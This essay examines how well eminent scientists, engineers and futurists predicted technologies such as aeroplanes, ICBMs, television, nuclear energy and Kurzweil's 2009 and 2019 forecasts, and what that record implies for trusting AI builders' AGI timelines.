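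The geometry is correct and helps explain why very large animals don't fly, but Newcomb held the speed fixed. The lift from a wing grows with the square of its speed, so the double-sized machine can support itself by flying about 41% faster. That takes more engine power per kilogram, which light petrol engines were starting to provide.

Newcomb also assumed that a larger machine had to be a scaled-up copy with rigid metal wings. He asked for a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers flew with cloth stretched over a braced wooden frame. Their two wings totalled about 47 square metres, roughly an eighth of the area of Newcomb's sheet.

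Newcomb also couldn't see how a pilot would land, and he thought no inventor had solved the problem even on paper. He wrote that a flying machine stays up only because it is moving, so once the pilot stops, "he falls a dead mass" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*). A pilot tilts the wing up while slowing down, which keeps most of the lift until the machine is just above the ground. People who built gliders already knew how to land. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s, and nearly all of them had ended safely.

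He left room for a discovery by claiming that carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force". In October 1903 he also thought it quite likely that in the twentieth century natural forces would carry people between continents faster than a bird. But he underestimated what inventors could do with the materials they had. By 1906 the Wrights had flown more than 24 miles in a single flight, yet Today in Science History also quotes a collection of his essays from that year in which he still called the case against long flights with known materials and forces as complete as a demonstration could be.

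### Bush and the long-range missile

Unlike Newcomb, an astronomer with no inside information, Vannevar Bush had about as much as anyone alive. He was an electrical engineer who had directed American military research during the Second World War. In December 1945 he dismissed the idea that a rocket could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and land on a chosen city. Time's *Defense* (1964) quotes him as saying he was confident that nobody would manage it "for a very long period of time to come" and that he wished the American public would leave it out of their thinking.

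Bush had good reason for doubt. The best existing rocket, the German V-2, could land within about ten miles of a target 200 miles away. If the error grew in proportion to distance, a 3,000-mile shot would miss by around 150 miles, too far for any atomic bomb of 1945 to destroy the target.

Other experts who studied the same rockets disagreed with Bush. *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) describes a group of scientists under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán who toured Germany as the war ended. In August 1945 they reported that a transoceanic rocket could be built. In their final report that December, the same month as Bush's remarks, the physicist Hugh Dryden predicted that another war would probably open with missiles fired from 1,000 to 6,000 miles away. Dryden knew the V-2 was inaccurate and named guidance as a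 key obstacle, but he treated it as a research problem. The group was partly wrong about the design, because they expected long-range missiles to have wings.

General Henry Arnold, who commissioned the study, made a similar forecast before he had seen a V-2. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*, he predicted in 1943 that a single fast, silent projectile would someday be able to destroy Washington. Arnold, a career officer, correctly forecast something that the country's leading science administrator got wrong.

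The American Atlas and the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missiles, both flew in 1957. The Atlas entered service late in 1959, fourteen years after Bush's remarks. That was much too soon for defence planners to ignore, even if fourteen years could be called "a very long period".

The main change was the development of thermonuclear bombs, which were typically hundreds of times more powerful than fission bombs and could be made small. A missile could therefore carry one and still destroy a city if it missed by some distance. Von Neumann had worked on the first atomic bombs, and Time credits him with arguing that the explosives could be made compact enough for a missile.

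Historians disagree about whether forecasts like Bush's helped cause the delay. Time blames such arguments for the United States starting its crash programme only in 1954. Gainor puts more weight on the weakness of early atomic bombs and the real technical difficulties. If Gainor is right, Bush judged the missile of 1945 fairly well but wrongly assumed that its warhead would stay the same. His prediction also stayed true for a few years partly because it helped delay the programme, if Time is right.

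### De Forest on television and the Moon

Lee de Forest invented the three-element vacuum tube, which made modern radio possible. He is a better test than most people on the list because he made so many predictions. In 1928 he thought television would never be practical in the home. Time's *Science* describes the receivers he had in mind, which spun a disc with a spiral of 48 holes eighteen times a second in front of a flickering neon tube. The viewer had to keep adjusting a knob to stop the picture from distorting, and the largest screens were about eighteen inches. De Forest said home television would need a new system, from another branch of physics, without the heavy rotating parts.

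De Forest's diagnosis was good. Electronic television replaced the spinning discs, and Philo Farnsworth had already transmitted the first fully electronic picture in September 1927. But De Forest got the timing wrong. He predicted in the magazine Radio Broadcast that affordable home sets would not be on sale within five years, and very likely not within twenty-five.

Builders of television made the opposite mistake and expected it too soon. In December 1926 Ernst Alexanderson, chief engineer of the Radio Corporation of America, predicted wireless moving pictures in the home within a few years, according to the Auckland Star's *Cinema by Wireless* (1926). David Sarnoff, the company's general manager, told Time in 1928 that television would be an art and an industry in five years, though he wouldn't promise a date for selling sets. Television became a mass product in the United States in the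 late 1940s, more than a decade after Sarnoff's five years had run out but well within de Forest's twenty-five, so a forecast midway between the enthusiasts' and the sceptic's would have been closer than either.

De Forest later softened his prediction that television in the home would "very likely" not arrive within twenty-five years. In the early 1930s he wrote in a radio magazine that it was still several years off.

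In February 1957, Lee de Forest made several predictions in one radio broadcast. They are useful as a set because nobody could pick and choose among them afterwards. Snopes' *Did the ‘Father of Radio’ Say Man Would Never Reach the Moon?* (2019) reproduces the news report. De Forest said that 1957 might become known as the year of the first artificial satellite, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October. He forecast television across the oceans within ten years. It took five, though it came by satellite rather than by the relay stations and upper-atmosphere reflections he had expected. But he was also "bold enough to say" that no one would ever travel to the Moon and back, "regardless of all future scientific advances".

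Less than three years later, he had changed his mind. In a January 1960 article about the year 2000, which Gizmodo's *The Father of Radio’s Stunningly Accurate 1960 Vision of the Year 2000* reprints at length, he expected people to have landed on the Moon and built a base there. He also predicted pocket telephones with screens, flat televisions on walls, machines that take dictation, a cure for cancer, mail delivered by atomic-powered missiles, and the ability to divert hurricanes. His predictions about electronics were the most accurate. Most of his failures were in medicine, transport and weather, although he correctly predicted organ transplants. He also wrongly expected sound waves to wash the dishes.

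### Promises that came too early

The mathematician John von Neumann helped to design the modern computer and led the team that produced the first computer weather forecasts. In a 1955 essay for Fortune, he suggested that within a few decades energy might be free, "just like the unmetered air", and that people would probably intervene in the climate on a scale hard to imagine. Nuclear fuel turned out to be cheap for the energy it gives, but most of the price of nuclear electricity comes from building and financing the plant and meeting safety rules. Weather control faced a more basic obstacle, because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere can grow until they spoil a long-range forecast, as Edward Lorenz showed in 1963. This also makes it very hard to know what an intervention will do.

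Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hinton was an expert on the software but not on hospital work, where radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to do, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the result. A program that finds one disease in one kind of image leaves most of that work in place. In 2025, American training programmes offered about 1,200 radiology places, a record. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

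That defence is partly fair, because AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But Hinton had also given career advice, and a medical student who followed it in 2016 would have avoided radiology, which was short of people nine years later. Alignment planners face a similar risk, because they also have to make long commitments based on someone else's forecast of what AI will soon do.

Musk's predictions about self-driving cars failed for a different reason, which was that the cars weren't ready. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised over a million robotaxis by the end of 2020. Neither happened. He had said the robotaxis would come "next year for sure", a phrase he used again in 2025 about superintelligence. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger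 seat. Musk had considered regulation, and warned in 2019 that some places wouldn't have approved the cars in time. His dates were wrong even though he was predicting his own company's product and had plenty of information about it and influence over it.

Arthur C. Clarke, by contrast, expected communications satellites to arrive later than they did. In 1945, as a radar officer in the Royal Air Force, he suggested that three satellites could relay radio signals around the world, perhaps in half a century. Each would orbit once every 24 hours and so stay above the same spot. The first satellite in such an orbit went up in 1964. Clarke had pictured large stations with crews to maintain them, but small automatic satellites were much easier to launch.

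### How people inside the field did

Ernest Rutherford's famous prediction about nuclear energy is hard to reconcile with the view that outsiders fail because they lack the relevant expertise, which implies that insiders should do much better. Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus, yet in September 1933 he called the idea of using atomic energy "moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a fuller version of the remark than most collections do. In it, Rutherford was speaking of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The Times report quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) lacks that qualification, and in it Rutherford dismisses anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms.

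Rutherford's qualified claim was right. His laboratory had just split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carries one million electron volts, the machine uses roughly six million times as much energy as the reactions release, and a better accelerator could not have closed that gap.

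Neutrons can enter a nucleus easily because they have no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel them. In January 1936, Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to make them in quantity using little energy. Fission, discovered in December 1938, a year after he died, provided a way, because a uranium nucleus releases more neutrons when it splits, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

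In an article that Backreaction summarises, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford saw the danger of atomic weapons and deliberately played down the prospect to delay them. Consistent with this, Badash and colleagues report that around 1930 Rutherford privately told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that work on nuclear transformations might someday matter for the country's defence. But he had also privately assured an old friend that atomic disintegration gave him no trouble sleeping. Jenkin's theory is hard to test, but if he is right, we can't infer what Rutherford expected from his "moonshine" remark.

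Other leading physicists disagreed about whether atomic energy could be released. Albert Einstein's remarks in December 1934 led to a headline calling such efforts fruitless, and in 1936 Niels Bohr thought the goal was becoming more remote as knowledge advanced. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his Nobel lecture of 1935. Lev Landau gave the most useful answer, in 1934, because he described a discovery to watch for. He doubted that charged particles would work, but said that if someone found a reaction in which neutrons release more neutrons, "one is all set". Einstein, Bohr and Joliot-Curie had all won Nobel Prizes by 1936, so a layperson couldn't have used eminence to choose between them.

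Badash and colleagues found only one person who seriously considered a chain reaction at the time, the physicist Leo Szilard. He kept it secret, so the best-informed forecast was missing from the public debate. Badash and colleagues also cite the biochemist Haldane, who predicted that usable atomic energy would arrive after Moon travel. He was at least right that it would arrive, and he made the prediction a decade before Einstein and Bohr sounded so doubtful.

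Insiders have made confident mistakes in other fields too. In 1901, by his own account, Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, and Wilbur said in 1908 that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, predicted in 1995 that the internet would collapse in 1996. It didn't, and in 1997 he blended his column and ate it in front of an audience.

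Thomas Edison, who had opened New York's first commercial power station, misjudged his own industry. The Buffalo Times' *Edison Says No* (1901) reported his view that sending electric power over long distances did not pay, but long-distance power lines became common. He was disagreeing with Kelvin, who expected people to harness the whole of Niagara Falls soon. Kelvin was wrong too, because the United States and Canada agreed in 1950 to leave part of the water flowing over the falls to preserve the scenery.

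Gordon Moore did much better. In 1965, as head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild, he predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade, from about 60 to about 65,000. The trend held well enough that in 1975 he only had to change his forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore had several advantages that most of the people in the table lacked. He was extending a measured trend in his own industry over a short period, and other engineers were working to keep it going.

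### Were they as accurate as they sounded?

Most of these speakers gave no probabilities, but a rough score is possible if each flat assertion counts as 95% confidence. The score leaves out Kelvin's prediction about windmills, which has no deadline, and the three predictions that Clarke and von Neumann softened with "perhaps", "may" or "probably". It includes de Forest's five-year claim about home television but not his other claim, which he qualified with "very likely". Of the eleven remaining predictions, four came true and seven did not.

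At 95% confidence, ten or eleven of the 11 predictions should have come true, but only four did. The Brier score is (4 × 0.0025 + 7 × 0.9025) / 11, or about 0.58, more than twice the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. If we assume 75% confidence instead, the score is 0.38, which is still worse than 0.25.

The choice of predictions matters far more. Another 129 correct predictions, with no more misses, would raise the share that came true to 95%. Eminent scientists could easily have made that many dull, correct predictions that nobody thought worth repeating. The score therefore shows that these particular statements deserved much less confidence than they expressed, but not that eminent people are usually overconfident.

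Eminent scientists and engineers seem to predict much better close to their own specialty. Four of the five flat predictions in the same discipline as the speaker's specialty came true, and none of the six from further away did. But someone looking for correct predictions is likely to find them close to the speaker's specialty, and anyone grading the distances already knows how the predictions turned out. If Musk's prediction counted as the same discipline because he runs a car company, the score would be four out of six. Experts can also be wrong within their own fields, as Rutherford, Edison and Wilbur Wright were. De Forest's 1957 broadcast is better evidence because one man made all the predictions on one occasion, but it contains only three.

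### Why dismissals and promises fail

In each of the wrong dismissals, the forecaster judged a particular method reasonably well, but the technology then arrived by another. Newcomb showed that a rigid metal machine of fixed speed would not scale up, De Forest that spinning discs would never make a good home television, and Rutherford that proton beams would never produce useful power. Bush had good reason to doubt a V-2 armed with a 1945 atomic bomb. De Forest and Rutherford also said that a different method might work, but people who repeated their remarks usually left that out.

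Kelvin's prediction and de Forest's claim about the Moon don't fit this pattern. Kelvin gave no method to criticise, and de Forest's claim covered every method. These two predictions are also the hardest to learn from, because neither man explained what would have changed his mind.

The wrong promises failed for more varied reasons. Von Neumann's free energy, Hinton's radiologists and Kelvin's Niagara fit a pattern in which optimists understand the technology but overlook cost, regulation and adoption. In about half of the cases, the technical part of the promise was wrong too: Musk's cars couldn't yet drive well enough, the physics of the atmosphere limited weather control, and early television needed a different technology from the one Alexanderson was demonstrating. An AI builder who has thought carefully about regulation and power supply may still be mistaken about the models.

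Clarke's well-known law, from his 1962 essay collection *Profiles of the Future*, holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. The forecasters' ages seem to fit the law. Newcomb was 66 in 1901, Kelvin was 72 when he wrote his letter, and de Forest was 83 when he ruled out reaching the Moon. But de Forest was 86 when he predicted a Moon base, so his age doesn't explain much.

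The law also looks more accurate than it is because people forget the dismissals that were correct. Newcomb's article on flight contains some of these. He pointed out that mathematicians had proved it impossible to square the circle by the classical methods. He also recalled that Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky, and that enthusiasts had mocked the scientists who called the idea absurd. The scientists were right, but people rarely quote them. Newcomb mainly complained about people who argue that nothing is impossible because science has produced many wonders, and that is a bad argument even though he was wrong about aeroplanes.

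Clarke's law is of limited use for predicting timelines. Nobody can disprove a claim that something is possible if the claim has no deadline, and most AI builders already agree that AGI is possible but disagree about when it will arrive. A planner can learn more by asking whether a late forecast depends on the limits of one method. LeCun, for example, doubts that language models alone can reach human-level AI. He may be right, as de Forest was about spinning discs, but that supports a late date only if nobody finds a better method soon.

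## How technology forecasters fared when whole lists were scored

Researchers can avoid the bias in collections of famous quotations by grading everything a person predicted, dull or striking. The results still depend on whose predictions they choose, what they count as one prediction, and how strictly they grade. A hit rate also leaves out whatever the forecaster failed to predict, so someone who made ten safe predictions in 1985 and never mentioned the internet could score 100%.

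### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

One of these projects began after Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Critics doubted that anyone could say much about the long-run future, given the record of past thinkers. Karnofsky asked Arb Research to check that record, as he describes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022).

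He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein by remembering the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction" and looking up who they were. That was a sensible way to avoid picking people known for good predictions, though one reader pointed out that writers may be counted among the Big Three partly because their imagined futures aged well.

Over about eight weeks, Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, and ignored their fiction. The researchers searched the text for wording typical of predictions and checked the results by hand. With help from contractors, they marked each prediction right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses). They also rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant people generally knew it already, a 3 meant it was speculative but followed an existing trend, and a 5 meant there was no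 trend to go on. Most predictions had no date, so the researchers usually filled in the average horizon of the same author's dated ones.

The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
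| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The writers differed much more on predictions with a difficulty of 4 or 5. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. He also contradicted himself about the common cold, predicting both that people would probably still be looking for a cure and that they would have conquered it, so one of the two had to be right.

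Karnofsky concluded that the overall record was "fine". He found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious. He admitted there is no clear standard for judging such a record, since getting half the predictions right would be excellent if nobody else expected those things, but poor if each was as likely as a coin toss. The difficulty ratings help, but the raters already knew what had happened, which can make a correct prediction look easier than it was. Karnofsky also chose not to have the writers' confidence assessed, so nobody can calculate their calibration or Brier scores from this project.

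### How much depends on the grader

Arb offered readers five dollars for each cell of its spreadsheet they persuaded it to change. Readers soon disputed some entries, including the grade for Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide radar net under an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The graders had marked it right, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post. A reader objected that no central computer flies the planes. The man who had collected the data agreed and changed the grade to ambiguous, but the reader thought it should be a miss.

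In another case, the graders stood by their mark. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The graders marked this wrong, although Sputnik flew in 1957. The reader thought that was unfair, but the surrounding passage is about an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon, so Heinlein clearly had mass travel in mind.

The spreadsheet for Clarke shows that his percentage score depends on many small grading decisions. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, he listed several jobs that the descendants of factory robots would be doing. Arb gave each job its own row and marked undersea exploration, heavy construction, crime fighting and nuclear plant inspection right, and companionship wrong, so one sentence produced at least four hits. The graders also marked as right Clarke's statement that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, though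 they noted that it was "almost too vague to mean anything".

Filling in a missing date can also decide a prediction's grade. In 1960 Clarke wrote that surgeons would certainly be able to operate on patients a world away one day. He gave no date, so the spreadsheet assigns 1997, and the graders marked the prediction wrong with the comment "Rare and dodgy". In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Clarke's prediction that AI in 2019 would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities" was marked ambiguous.

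Dan Luu, a software engineer who did his own study of futurists in 2022, thinks the project was too generous. He would count near misses as misses, and he would not have graded many of the hits, such as a string of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting and a prediction that something "may well" happen. Luu also accuses Karnofsky of rounding up in favour of a conclusion he already held. The last column of the table counts every near miss as a miss, which lowers the scores by 4 to 9 percentage points. Nobody has worked out how far the scores would fall if a strict grader also removed the vague predictions.

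A language model can now redo part of the grading with little human effort. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a model find and grade the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Of ten predictions that matched Arb's, the model gave seven the same grade as Arb did. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions to bring the model's grades closer to the human ones, so graders working independently might agree less often.

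### Futurists and technologists

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions exactly as written. Several, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, had made predictions too vague to score. Others had made only a few predictions that had come due, and Luu found none of those correct. He could calculate a meaningful hit rate for just three people: Patrick Dixon, a business writer (10%); Ray Kurzweil, an inventor (7%); and Michio Kaku, a physicist (3%).

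Kaku's low score is the most surprising, because he interviewed more than 150 scientists for his 1997 book *Visions*. He argued that physicists were particularly good at predicting the broad outlines of the future. Unlike most of the other futurists, he saw that the usual way of shrinking chips would run into trouble. But he was too sure about when this would happen and that computers using light, molecules or DNA would replace them. He expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020. Luu read only about half of the book, going straight through from the beginning to avoid cherry-picking, and left out everything Kaku said "may" happen.

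A forecaster can get a trend right and its consequence wrong, as Dixon did. In 1998 he correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead.

Luu contrasts the futurists with technologists who knew their subject. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who worked at Amazon and Google, made nine gradable predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9, or 50%, and would give him seven or eight for getting the direction right. In internal memos from the 1990s, Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft executives predicted that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. The memos gave no dates that Luu could score, but he found their general picture uncannily accurate.

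Luu points out a serious weakness in this comparison. He took the futurists from a list that someone else had made, and all of them did badly. He then picked people with decent records from memory, so the second group was bound to look better, perhaps even if knowing the subject made no difference. Luu doubts that Yegge was just lucky, because Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. But a score of 4.5 out of nine is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

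The technologists may also have done well because of where they worked. Luu used to find the Microsoft memos eerily prescient, but after he joined Google in 2013, he found that many trends that were hard to see from outside, such as how important mobile phones had become, were fairly obvious from inside. This suggests that the technologists' success came more from information than from talent. But information wasn't always enough, since Steve Ballmer, who succeeded Gates as chief executive, had equally good information and still said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get any significant market share.

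The highest score in Luu's study belongs to Bryan Caplan, an economist rather than a technologist. Caplan reports winning 23 of 23 public bets, mostly by taking the safe side when other people made rash claims. This method works well against overconfident forecasters, but Luu notes that someone using it will never predict a big change until that change is already very likely. It wouldn't give someone planning alignment research much advance warning of AGI.

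### Kurzweil's record, from 94% to 7%

Kurzweil is the most useful person on Luu's list for judging AI builders, because he is an eminent engineer whose predictions were mostly about computing. He invented the first scanner that could read any typeface, built a reading machine for blind people, and developed commercial speech recognition. He has also published unusually many predictions with dates, and several people have graded them.

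In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", or 86% in total. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that earlier that year he had counted 108 predictions in the book and claimed credit for 102, or 94%. His own score for the same book thus fell by eight points when he divided up its predictions differently.

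In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's book into 172 statements. Nine volunteers each received the statements in a different random order and graded as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, graded the statements more harshly.

| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
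|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94%, including "essentially correct" | 3%, including two about ten years off |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86%, including "essentially correct" | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42%, including "weakly true" | 46%, including "weakly false" |
| The website's volunteers | From the same book | 30%, including "weakly true" | 57%, including "weakly false" |
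| Luu | 59, for dates up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The 86% and 7% figures come from overlapping but different lists of predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86% figure, citing Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded that list, which overlaps with Kurzweil's own but adds forecasts for 2019 that were less accurate. The rest of the gap comes from grading, and some predictions on both lists received opposite grades.

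One of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 was "Cables are disappearing", followed by a statement that computer accessories use wireless links. Kurzweil graded it correct because Bluetooth and Wi-Fi were spreading, and pointed out that he hadn't said cables would be gone by 2009. Luu graded it wrong because even in 2022 cables hadn't come close to disappearing. They disagreed about whether cables had to have disappeared or only begun to. A grading rule written in 1999 could have settled this, for example by requiring that most keyboards, mice and printers sold in 2009 be wireless.

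Kurzweil also predicted that people would use glasses with built-in displays. He counted this as correct because some military units had them and a few companies sold them, and said he had never claimed they would be common. Luu answered that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so such limited use can't count as a successful prediction. A forecaster should get no credit for a prediction if, on a generous reading, it was already true when it was made. IEEE Spectrum makes the same objection to Kurzweil's 2005 claim that computers would disappear by 2010. If he only meant that phones and other small devices would do a computer's work, many people in his audience probably already had such a device in their pockets.

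The gap between graders widens further when a prediction combines several claims. Kurzweil predicted computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. He called this essentially correct, but Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers had appeared. Suppose a forecaster always makes four claims together and gets each one right 60% of the time. Scoring each claim separately gives 60%, while requiring all four to be right gives 0.6⁴, or about 13%, if the claims are independent.

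Scoring the parts of a prediction separately can also make a forecaster look more accurate than they are. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil one hit out of two even though the only interesting claim was wrong.

Kurzweil argues for being generous about dates. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which means holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a person's. If that happens in 2033 instead, Kurzweil says, he will have lost the bet but his view of the future will still be "essentially correct". An error of four years would be very small in a forecast made decades ahead, but many of his misses were larger. He expected computers to do most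 of the driving by 2019, and in 2026 people still do most of it.

Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at judging his own record. That seems fair, but Armstrong's claim that even a 30% hit rate is far better than chance is hard to check, because nobody knows what chance would be for such varied predictions. Luu adds that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, such as that the world economy wouldn't collapse. Kurzweil's overall hit rate may therefore be a poor guide to his bolder claims.

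### Organised forecasts, horizons and kinds of technology

Researchers have also graded lists of forecasts that experts made as part of their job. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Karnofsky cites a 2002 paper by Richard Albright in which judges found about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, took Kahn and Wiener to be 90% to 95% confident and called them grossly overconfident. At 90% confidence, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

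Karnofsky draws a different lesson, arguing that people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right and look foolish only because they sound so certain. If Kahn and Wiener had given every prediction a 45% chance, their Brier score would have been just under 0.25. They would have been well calibrated, but their forecasts would not have distinguished the predictions that came true from those that didn't. Karnofsky also cites two other studies of technology forecasts, which found overall accuracy of 76% and 37%. The difference may only reflect one set of forecasts being easier.

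Accuracy varied by subject. Albright's judges accepted about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications, but fewer than half of those in other fields. One reader who had graded some of Kurzweil's predictions noticed that those about software had held up much better than those about hardware and biology. In biology, for example, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He wrote that it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu puts the American figure at about 0.2 years.

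The three science fiction writers were also better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would affect the economy or culture. Leaving out ambiguous cases, Karnofsky's figures give these results:

| Writer | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
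| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |

The difference is in the same direction for all three, though the numbers for Asimov and Heinlein are small. It suggests that a builder's forecast of when AGI will first exist deserves more trust than their forecast of when it will replace most office workers.

Kurzweil's book also allows a rough comparison of shorter and longer forecasts, because it covers both 2009 and 2019. The volunteers' grades for 2009 were about evenly split between true and false. Armstrong collected grades for 105 statements about 2019 in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). False grades outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and 52% of all grades were flatly false. Luu averaged the grades for each statement and found only three clearly true. The longer horizon probably made the forecasts worse, but Kurzweil also made bolder claims about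 2019 than about 2009, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Some of the predictions Kurzweil got wrong for 2019 now seem to have been too early. He expected computers to make their own art and music in every field, and people to form deep relationships with artificial personalities. Both were much easier to find in 2026 than in 2019. They should still count as misses for 2019, but someone who had expected them around 2026 would have been well prepared.

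### The engineers on the lists

These studies scored futurists and writers, so they include only a few engineers. Heinlein, a former aeronautical engineer for the US Navy, did worst of the three science fiction writers. He did especially badly on space travel, which was fairly close to his old job. Asimov, a biochemist, did much better on difficult predictions. But three people are far too few to show whether engineering training helps or hurts.

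Kurzweil, Kaku and Yegge were all highly capable, so capability alone can't explain why Yegge did so much better. Luu says forecasters are accurate when they know their subject in detail and study their own mistakes. He says undergraduates were already learning in the late 1990s that chips would not keep getting faster in the old way. Kurzweil extended the curve of chip speed anyway, because he looked at its shape and not at what was producing it.

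This explanation doesn't account for Kurzweil's large errors about speech recognition, the field he knew best. He founded a company in 1982 to build a typewriter that took dictation and expected to have one by 1985. Luu thinks speech recognition became good enough to use, with major corrections, only around 2013, almost thirty years after Kurzweil's date. Kurzweil also predicted that most text would be dictated by 2009. He graded that "partially correct", while admitting that most text wasn't dictated.

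The evidence therefore only weakly favours knowledge of the subject over general brilliance, and much of it comes from people whom Luu chose because he remembered them being right. Which subject the forecaster knows also matters. Luu examined a well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive and found that its result ranged from 34% to 88%, depending mainly on how much cheaper computing became. He objected that the person who estimated the price of computing was not a deep expert in chips. Someone who designs language models may also lack that expertise.

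## When technical skill carries over to forecasting

Luu found that forecasters do well when they know their subject in detail, and few people know AI systems in more detail than those who build them. Someone who believes a builder's date for AGI is probably reasoning like this, perhaps without spelling it out:

1. This person builds AI systems superbly.
2. Building them superbly takes understanding.
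3. That understanding includes what will become possible, and when.
4. So this person's date for AGI is reliable.

Researchers and engineers can often truthfully claim to have built AI systems, though hundreds of people may work on a large model, and outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count superior, reproducible performance as part of expertise, and note that some researchers go by credentials or reputation instead. Builders have shown that kind of performance in building AI systems, but none has shown it in predicting when AGI will arrive.

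Building a system takes some understanding of it, but less than one might think, because engineers can fix a problem without fully knowing its cause. In a 2022 paper on the language model PaLM, Google's researchers reported that the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions during training. Each time, they went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data, and the jump didn't recur. But when they trained a different saved copy on the same data, the loss didn't jump, so bad data alone couldn't have been the cause.

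AGI may depend on methods that nobody has found yet, so even someone who fully understood today's systems would not know when it will arrive. An engineer who does know something about the future may still be far too confident about it.

### When experience leads to good judgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition was often excellent. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and the expert has learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

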